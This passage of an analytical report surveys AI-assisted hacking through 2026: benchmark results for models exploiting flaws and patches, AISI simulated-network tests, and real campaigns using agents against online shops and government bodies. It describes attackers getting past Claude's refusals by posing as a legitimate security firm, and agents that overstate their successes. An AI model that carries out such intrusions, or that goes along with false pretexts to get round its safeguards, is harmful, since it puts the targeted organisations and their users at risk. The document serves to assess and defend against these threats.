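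In April 2026, RAND repeated its test with an AI agent in place of the beginners. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two newer Claude models. It solved each one in under an hour, including those that almost nobody had solved in eight hours with a chatbot. Fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

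An agent removes the obstacle that Hutchins described. It runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again, so the user no longer has to understand what went wrong. The models were also newer than those in the trial, so the result can't separate the effect of using an agent from the effect of using newer models. No beginner took part, though it is hard to see what one would have needed to contribute.

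Sperisen and colleagues infer that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. That seems reasonable for a single system with a known flaw, like the one at the Irish hospital. But nobody was defending the practice systems, and real networks can be harder to break into. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), published in November, an agent working alone on a test network failed to get into any of the internal machines.

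Hughes and colleagues extended their study of the forums to 10 July 2026 and found that many criminals had started using Claude since January, mainly for the ordinary programming that any business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others had finished a piece of software with AI and were asking how to make money from it.

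## Finding and exploiting software flaws

The criminals who attacked the HSE probably got into one hospital through an unpatched flaw that other people had found. Finding a new flaw, or working out how to use one from a short public notice, has usually taken a specialist. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, is the best-known warning that this was changing. The company wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Academics had made a more limited version of this claim two years earlier, on much weaker evidence.

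### From flaw to patch

A large program has millions of lines of code, and a flaw can be as small as one missing check. Specialists look for flaws by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means feeding the program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing takes little effort, but it tends to miss flaws that need an unlikely combination of conditions. According to Anthropic, one flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services depend on, went unnoticed for 16 years even though automated tools had run the faulty line five million times.

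Next, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, usually by writing an input that triggers it (a proof of concept). If the flaw lets a program access memory it shouldn't, a checking tool can detect that automatically. Logic errors are harder to confirm. A login page that lets people in without a password doesn't crash, so whoever is checking has to know what the page was supposed to do.

Turning a crash into a break-in takes much more work. Operating systems and browsers have several layers of defence, and a single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, so an attacker may have to combine three or four flaws to take control of a machine. Few people could do this, and a difficult exploit could take them weeks.

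Finally, the software's maintainers write a patch and users install it, often slowly. The patch protects the people who install it, but attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Specialists call a flaw an N-day, or one-day, once it is public but some machines still lack the patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Slow patching was tolerable partly because so few people could write exploits quickly.

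### The claims of 2024

In February 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that AI agents could hack websites. Rohlf (2024) disputed this the same month in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. The Illinois researchers later described those websites as toys, and in April they turned to real software.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of an AI agent on 15 published flaws in open-source software. The agent had a web browser, a search tool, a command line and the official description of each flaw. Using GPT-4, it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts, and 40% of all attempts succeeded. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw, although it identified the right flaw in five cases.

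An attempt cost $3.52 on average, so at a 40% success rate, a working exploit cost $8.80. The researchers compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour.

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the official database entries linked to them. The agent could search the web, so it might have found these exploits and copied them. Outsiders could not check this because the researchers had published neither their prompts nor the agent's output. Rohlf also gave GPT-4 one flaw's description and nothing else. It failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploit contained.

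The objection is strong, and it also undermines the cost comparison, because a human with a public exploit to copy might not need half an hour. But it casts more doubt on what the experiment proved about AI's ability than on what an attacker could do with such an agent. Criminals mostly use known flaws, so an agent that looks up an exploit and gets it working for $9 is of some use to them even if it has discovered nothing.

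The Illinois group had noticed that a single agent tended to settle on one kind of attack and never went back to try another. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (June 2024), Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues had a planning agent explore the target and send out specialised agents. On 14 flaws, the teams did up to 4.3 times better than earlier designs. The researchers used "zero-day" to mean a flaw unknown to the agent, though it normally means one unknown to the software's makers. *AutoPentest* (2025) also objected that the agents had received official descriptions of the flaws, but the group's own account contradicts this.

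### Big Sleep, the AI Cyber Challenge and Opus 4.6

This argument doesn't apply to a real zero-day, because there is no published exploit to copy. Late in 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found one in SQLite, a database program in most phones and browsers. The developers fixed it before it reached an official release, so it put no ordinary users at risk. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, later called this "the watershed moment", according to the website Live in the Future.

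The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US military's research agency DARPA, ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the systems found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average task cost about $150. The contest focused on defence, so the results don't show how well the systems could carry out attacks.

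Early in 2026, people who maintain open-source software noticed that AI-written security reports were getting better. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) collects some of their accounts. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the core of the Linux operating system, said that months earlier the reports had been obviously poor "AI slop", but that good, real ones had started to arrive about a month before he spoke. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the file-transfer program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports.

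Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws. The company reported 112 bugs that the model had found to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all were genuine. But when Anthropic's researchers asked the model to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. This gap favoured defenders, who can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

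### What Mythos Preview could do

That gap closed in April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe testing Anthropic's next model, which the company released only to selected organisations. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask an agent running Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they gave each copy of the agent a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. The agent read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report with a proof of concept. Another copy then filtered out reports of minor problems.

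They also ran two comparisons with the earlier model. In the first, they repeated the Firefox experiment. In the second, they ran one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where programs in about a thousand open-source projects take in data, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes of the two mildest grades | about 250–275 | 595 |
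| Complete takeovers of a program (grade 5) | 0 | 10 |

The Firefox result is good evidence of a jump in ability between the models, because both had the same task. It is weaker evidence of danger to people browsing the web. Firefox 148 had already fixed the flaws, and the test used a stand-in for part of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would also have to get past the sandbox. Mythos helped the researchers do that in a separate case, where visiting a web page would have given an attacker control of the computer's operating system.

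The ten takeovers were of fully patched programs, so the model could not have relied on old flaws that someone had neglected to fix. The model made only one attempt per entry point, so ten is a low estimate of what a determined attacker would find by trying repeatedly, though it is also a small share of 7,000.

Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but it could describe very few because less than 1% had been fixed when it published. For some of the others, it published digital fingerprints of its reports. These will let outsiders confirm later that the company had the reports in April, but not that the reports were correct.

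Security professionals hired by Anthropic provided the main check on the larger claim. They reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if this held for the rest, they had more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities. That extrapolation is doubtful because the company sent its most severe findings for human review first, so the 198 were probably not typical. The reviewers may also have been influenced by the model's rating if they saw it before making their own. Still, the check makes it unlikely that most of the findings were imaginary.

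Some of the exploits needed very little human skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a way to take over a machine remotely, went home, and had a working exploit the next morning. With no human help after the first request, the model also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers. The flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain machines.

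Mythos also found weaknesses in the most popular cryptography libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data and verify identities. Such weaknesses can let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, or read encrypted messages. According to Carlini and colleagues, all of them came from mistakes in the code, so a patch can fix them without replacing the encryption method. One critical flaw, which let an attacker bypass the certificate check, became public on the day of the announcement.

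The model found flaws in Linux that attackers could reach over a network, but Linux's layers of defence stopped it from producing a working remote exploit in several thousand scans. When it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, it combined up to four flaws to take full control. It also found a flaw in the software that separates customers' programs on shared cloud computers, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

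According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos gained these abilities through general improvements in programming and reasoning, and Anthropic had not trained it specifically for them. If so, other developers' models were likely to gain them too as they improved, whatever Anthropic did with its own.

### The cost of the OpenBSD flaw

The most famous finding was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers connections over the internet's main protocol. Willison checked this against OpenBSD's public records and found a fix dated 25 March in code about 27 years old.

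The search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, the expected cost of finding it is the cost of the whole search. A single success is a poor guide to those odds, though, and another thousand runs might find the flaw several times or not at all.

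The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in total, each cost about $500, which is very cheap for the maintainers of an important operating system. The price may be less attractive to a criminal, because the OpenBSD flaw crashes machines without giving access to anything on them, and there is little money in that for someone who can already get into companies by phishing.

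### Whether smaller models could find the same flaws

The most widely quoted doubt came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed small, cheap models code containing flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text). Only one model completely worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

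Fort concluded that the advantage lay more in the system around a model, which chooses where to look and checks the results, than in the model itself. He noted that he had given the models only the relevant piece of code, with some context, so they didn't have to search for it. He also noted that he had asked them to reason about exploits but not to build any.

This is a large difference, because Mythos had to find the flawed code among hundreds of files. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that AISLE's OpenBSD prompt even hinted at the calculation that went wrong. It also describes an experiment in which the security company Semgrep gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep named the function to look at. That is hard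 to reconcile with Fort's eight out of eight on FreeBSD, unless the wording of the question explains much of the difference.

A reader on X pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after it had been fixed. Fort then tested six models three times each on the corrected code, and they wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of 18 attempts. At that rate, a search through 1,000 safe functions would produce about 670 false reports. The real rate might well be lower, since most safe code doesn't resemble flawed code as closely as repaired code does. A system that runs the program can also discard many false reports automatically, but that filtering supports Fort's point about the surrounding system more than the idea that small models are enough.

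AISLE has stronger evidence from its real work. Stenberg had Mythos scan curl in May and got one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. He called the publicity around the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". AISLE's system then found six more vulnerabilities in the repaired code. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the system also found three flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished there. These cases show that Mythos misses real flaws, so a nearly clean scan doesn't mean that code is safe. But AISLE's system has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its results aren't evidence that small models can replace Mythos.

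By contrast, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 and credited 271 of them to Mythos. Curl does one fairly narrow job, and every major AI tool had already checked it, while a browser is vastly more complicated. I expect most important software to be more like Firefox.

The doubts about building exploits are weaker. On ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Mythos reached full control in 16 to 18 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one or two. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on more general hacking tests and cost less to run.

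Nearly everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Anthropic and AISLE both have products to sell, and Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's work when he called Mythos "marketing hype", apparently advises AISLE. The evidence suggests that several AI systems could find serious flaws by April 2026, and that Mythos was much better than the others at exploiting them.

### Turning patches into exploits

For most attackers, known flaws are more useful than new ones. In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues tested how quickly Anthropic's models could exploit a flaw given little more than the patch. They chose 18 patches for Firefox and 21 for Windows. The Windows test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code for Windows, so the models had to work from the compiled program.

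| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could set off | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Fixes typically appeared in Firefox's public code 19 days before they were released to users. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's computers, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

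Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos could trigger 13 of them, and it used one rated "unlikely" to take full control. Such ratings help companies decide what to patch first, and Microsoft based them on what human attackers could do.

The tests covered only part of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked on one component of the browser, and the Windows ones helped only someone who already had an account on the machine. An attacker must still find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues also go beyond their results when they write that one person can turn a month of patches into exploits "in a single afternoon", since Mythos failed to exploit most of the patches in both groups. But an attacker needs only one working exploit, and the time defenders have to install a patch has shrunk from weeks to hours.

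### What attackers did in 2026

In May, about 18 months after Big Sleep's discovery, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). A criminal group planned to use it against many victims at once, but the group's own mistakes probably interfered. Google told the tool's makers, who fixed the flaw. This was a clear case of attackers using AI, with no known damage.

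Larger effects showed up in the statistics that autumn. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reported that newly published flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers had exploited 141 of the year's new flaws by then, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, or about 11 a month.

Google attributed the increase mainly to attackers using known flaws faster, not to a flood of zero-days. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, thought it possible that attackers found it easier to have AI compare patches than to look for new flaws, which would fit the results of Anthropic's June test. The figures alone don't show how many of the exploits involved AI. Zero-day exploits also increased, to 22 in August from an average of eight a month in 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

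The flaws that AI finds also tend to be serious. About half of them let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). This may be partly because researchers have the most reason to use AI to search important software for its worst flaws.

So far attackers haven't favoured flaws found with AI's help over others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 1,061 such published flaws and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them in the first half of 2026. That is 1.3%, roughly the same as for all flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* took this to mean that the threat level had not changed, but if AI doubled the number of published flaws and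 attackers kept using the same share, they would use twice as many. VulnCheck's count is also weak evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI themselves, because they have no reason to publish them.

In November Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no human involved. Its analysts had found a server, left exposed to the internet, that held a set of AI agents called exploit_agent. The agents compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. Notes in the files were in Russian, and the targets seemed to include French media, entertainment and education websites.

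The server also held data stolen from victims and ordinary tools for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites, so the attackers may have got in without the AI-written exploits. One note described the system as a pilot. Google's analysts added that defenders now also have to spend time ruling out many AI-written exploits that supposedly work but don't.

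## Running a whole intrusion with little human help

The exploit_agent system that Google found could discover and exploit a flaw without human help, but it is unclear how much it could do once inside. A year earlier, well-known experts had doubted that AI could carry out a whole attack. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, from autumn 2025, Bruce Schneier considered whether anyone could get an AI to break into a network just by telling it to. He said of early experiments that "the results aren't great", though they weren't zero, and he expected them to improve.

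John Halstead, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, was discussing harder targets, such as power grids and other vital systems, when he spoke of "a very high capability bar". Attacking them takes many different skills and a lot of independent work in unfamiliar surroundings. Juraj Jánošík of ESET thought AI was still far from acting without a human to give it a purpose, but that is an odd standard for danger because choosing a purpose is the easiest part of the job. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also judged that year that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

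### Why a whole attack is harder than its stages

A hacker who uses AI for one stage of an attack supplies the right material, checks the answer and decides what to do next. An agent running the whole attack has to do all of that itself. After it gets into one computer, it still has to find out what else is on the network, which accounts matter and where the valuable data is. It may find a password in the first hour that opens a machine it discovers in the tenth.

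Small errors also add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If any failure ends the attack, the agent will finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). Raising its success rate at each step to 97% would bring that to only 38%. But if the agent stays at 95%, notices when a step has failed and can retry it once at the same odds, it will finish about 92%. Being able to recover from a mistake therefore helps more than being slightly better at every step, although in a real attack an agent that has misunderstood the network may fail the same way twice, and a failed attempt may alert a defender.

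Long attacks are also difficult because a model can take in only so much text at once, and hours of output from dozens of machines soon exceed that limit. The agent has to keep notes and reread them, and a wrong note, such as a password that never worked, can waste hours.

Models were still poor at much of this in early 2026. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models available by the end of January on hacking puzzles. The models quickly solved the easy and moderately hard ones but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they couldn't debug their work or change course after an error. Each puzzle tests a fairly narrow skill, so an agent that couldn't recover from an error in one was unlikely to get through a whole network.

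### Simulated attacks without defenders

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most useful series of tests. The series began with similar puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

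AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", to test whether models could combine such skills. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in by phishing or exploiting a flaw from outside. It can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A second network, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control machinery.

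| Model | Network | Attempts that finished | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not stated |

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes three attempts that completed all 32. The other seven must have averaged about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6's average. The new model's advantage therefore came largely from the three complete attempts. An attacker who can retry cheaply needs only one complete attempt to succeed.

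AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, covers the newer version of Mythos Preview. The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, because each version had only ten attempts. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before. The April version had got stuck in that network's ordinary office computers, so its failure was not evidence of whether it could attack machinery.

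Both networks lacked active defenders and defensive software, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. That is a fair conclusion, although many real organisations are weakly defended, as the HSE was.

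Two networks are also a small sample. *RangeFactory* (2026), published in August, describes a system that automatically assembles practice networks from separate vulnerable machines. The system produced 1,148 networks with 287 different attack chains. The frontier agents tested on them were much better at breaking into the first machines than at continuing through the network. So even that summer, success in AISI's networks didn't mean that an agent could get through most others.

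AISI has also measured the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This fits Schneier's low opinion of the results at the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

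AISI caps these tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, but the cap makes the absolute figures too low. The figures are also unreliable at the upper end. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

The Last Ones also became too easy for later models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reached about the level of Opus 4.5. AISI estimated that the open-weight models were about seven months behind on this kind of test, but couldn't tell whether they failed because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long attack.

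### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder network that it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC had helped review the design. In the earlier networks, AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find. Zero Energy had stronger protection and no planted path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

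Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for the office, research and network management, a special workstation for administrators, and software on each computer that monitors for suspicious activity. The agent started with a connection to the network but no password for it. Its only instruction was to gain control of the Windows computers in the research department.

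| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

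The most informative comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could nearly finish The Last Ones, where AISI had made sure that a path existed, but never solved Zero Energy. The two newer models did more than follow known attacks. They formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier networks. Liu and colleagues had described nearly the opposite behavior in February, when models gave up at the first error.

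*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) includes AISI's long list of caveats, some of which make the result less impressive. A mistake in the router's settings let the models skip part of the attack, because they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

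The lack of a security team matters more. The protective software ran automatically, but nobody, human or AI, watched for alerts or responded to them. The better model's median run lasted over 15 hours, so a competent team would have had that long to notice something and cut the agent off, though nobody yet knows how often one would.

Other differences probably made the test harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten accounts and old machines that build up in a real company. It also had no cloud services, which most companies use and which might have helped either the attacker or the defender. AISI thought a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results further.

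For the test, OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. Those safeguards are an obstacle to misuse for now, but they will matter less if an open-weight model becomes equally capable.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Attackers were using AI models in intrusions before any model could finish AISI's tests. On 27 August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health services, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

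Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped the criminal get into networks and collected passwords. It then sorted through the stolen files, used victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes to suit each victim. Anthropic didn't disclose how many victims paid. This work would normally take several people. The criminal still directed it, so the case is good evidence that one person using AI could do the work of a group, but weaker evidence that AI could do it alone.

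In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published on 13 November, describes attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers had built a system around Claude Code that split each attack into small tasks. They told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and testing its clients' defences.

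Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude explored the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data by value. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from exploring to attacking or to decide what to steal.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, put the number of successful attacks at up to four, which is at most about 13% of the targets. Claude's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check it.

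Many security researchers were unimpressed. The most serious complaint was that Anthropic had published no internet addresses, file fingerprints or other technical traces, so companies couldn't use the report to look for the same attackers in their own networks, and outsiders couldn't check its claims. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why models would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when everyone else got refusals and nonsense. Others, including Kevin Beaumont, pointed out that the attackers had used familiar tools and invented nothing new.

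The complaint about evidence was justified. Anthropic had legal and security reasons to withhold details about victims, but these hardly explain why it published no technical traces at all. Part of the answer to Tentler's question is that the attackers lied to Claude about who they were, and Anthropic reported that they got plenty of nonsense too. The tools were indeed familiar, but having a model choose and run them was new.

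The 80 to 90% figure is less informative than it sounds because Anthropic didn't explain how it measured the share, and a count of actions would give a scan of one machine as much weight as the decision to break into a bank. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) described the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI". This overstates AI's role, since people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Schneier's description of results that weren't zero but weren't great fits the campaign fairly well.

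### The campaigns of autumn 2026

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, also mentions a reported case from mid-August 2026 in which suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in one Asian country. That month the Israeli firm Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the AI coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. In September it described a series of agent-driven attacks that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

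These looked like isolated cases at first. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In the summer's best-known AI intrusions, models under test had broken into outside systems, mostly by basic means. On 25 September, a Chinese-speaking hacker started the largest campaign with detailed public records.

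Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge discovered the operation because the hacker was careless. From about 2 October, he searched the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, a free program for coordinating AI agents. He found about two dozen being used maliciously and could watch what the agents were doing. Reuters independently reviewed the hacker's records and identified the victims. Its account appears in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

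The hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, outlining a few preferred tactics, and directed them to attack online shops and other commercial sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents apparently ran on a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. By mid-October, they had broken into roughly 100 of the more than 1,200 sites. The breached sites included those of the farm equipment maker Deere, the home appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Fagerland estimated that the model fees came to about $5,000.

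| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100 ÷ 1,200 | about 8%, or one site in twelve |
| Cost per attempt | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 | about $4.20 |
| Cost per breach | $5,000 ÷ 100 | about $50 |

The $50 cost per success includes the eleven failures for each success, but not the hacker's time or any servers. All three results are approximate because the campaign was still going on. A success rate of 8% would be poor for a human specialist spending days on each site, but the hacker could afford it because each attempt cost only about $4.

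A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. A hundred break-ins would therefore take 2,300 hours, or more than a year for one person working 40 hours a week. The agents completed them in about three weeks, along with all the failed attempts, by working on many sites at once without stopping.

The agents could also recover from failure. When they found no weakness in one large company's main public application, they searched digital records for other systems connected with the company. They found a control panel, discovered a subtle weakness in how it handled data, and after hours of trial and error reported that they could make the server run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning the work of unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools.

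This evidence is much better than what Anthropic published in November 2025, because Reuters examined the records and some victims confirmed the break-ins. But most of the companies listed didn't reply to Reuters, so the figure of about 100 rests largely on the hacker's own records, and agents have been known to exaggerate their successes.

Breaking into a website also doesn't mean taking over the company behind it. SharkNinja told Reuters that the agents had reached a standalone site that held only product support information. The site connected with Cummins belonged to an outside supplier. Many of these breaches may have gone little further than the HSE attack had in its first week, when a workstation was infected.

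Reuters couldn't determine how much data the hacker took, if any. Deere said it had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed", and Cummins was still investigating. What the hacker stole or sold is unknown, so it is unclear whether each breach was worth the $50 it cost. Other Cairn users had clearer aims. Fagerland saw one steal a large collection of credit card data and another try to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

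On 18 October, Dax Raad, the founder of OpenCode, a platform for programming with AI, wrote that an autonomous AI model had been attacking the company's systems without a break for 48 hours. Forlini reported that the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of OpenCode's users and spent their money. Some people lost as much as $1,700. The total can't be worked out from these figures, because most of those affected may have lost far less. The public account also doesn't establish how Raad knew that a model was working alone, although two days of constant attempts would be consistent with that.

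By late November the NCSC had changed its assessment. It had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with ready-made systems of agents, which security professionals had developed to test their clients' defences. The NCSC named Cairn and five others, of which Artex was getting the most attention. Attackers could run them cheaply on open-weight models, or on commercial models bought through illegal resellers.

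None of the weaknesses these systems exploited were new, and the NCSC thought ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The October campaign is consistent with that view, since eleven of the twelve sites withstood the attack. But an agent that searches everything can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes, when it might once have stayed hidden for years.

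The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. AISI's tests gave models no reason to avoid detection, and attackers don't seem to have put much effort into making agents quieter yet. The NCSC warned that later systems might be stealthier. For now, a defender who is watching has a good chance of catching an agent during the many hours an intrusion takes, but many companies have nobody watching at night.

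## AI models that broke into outside systems during tests

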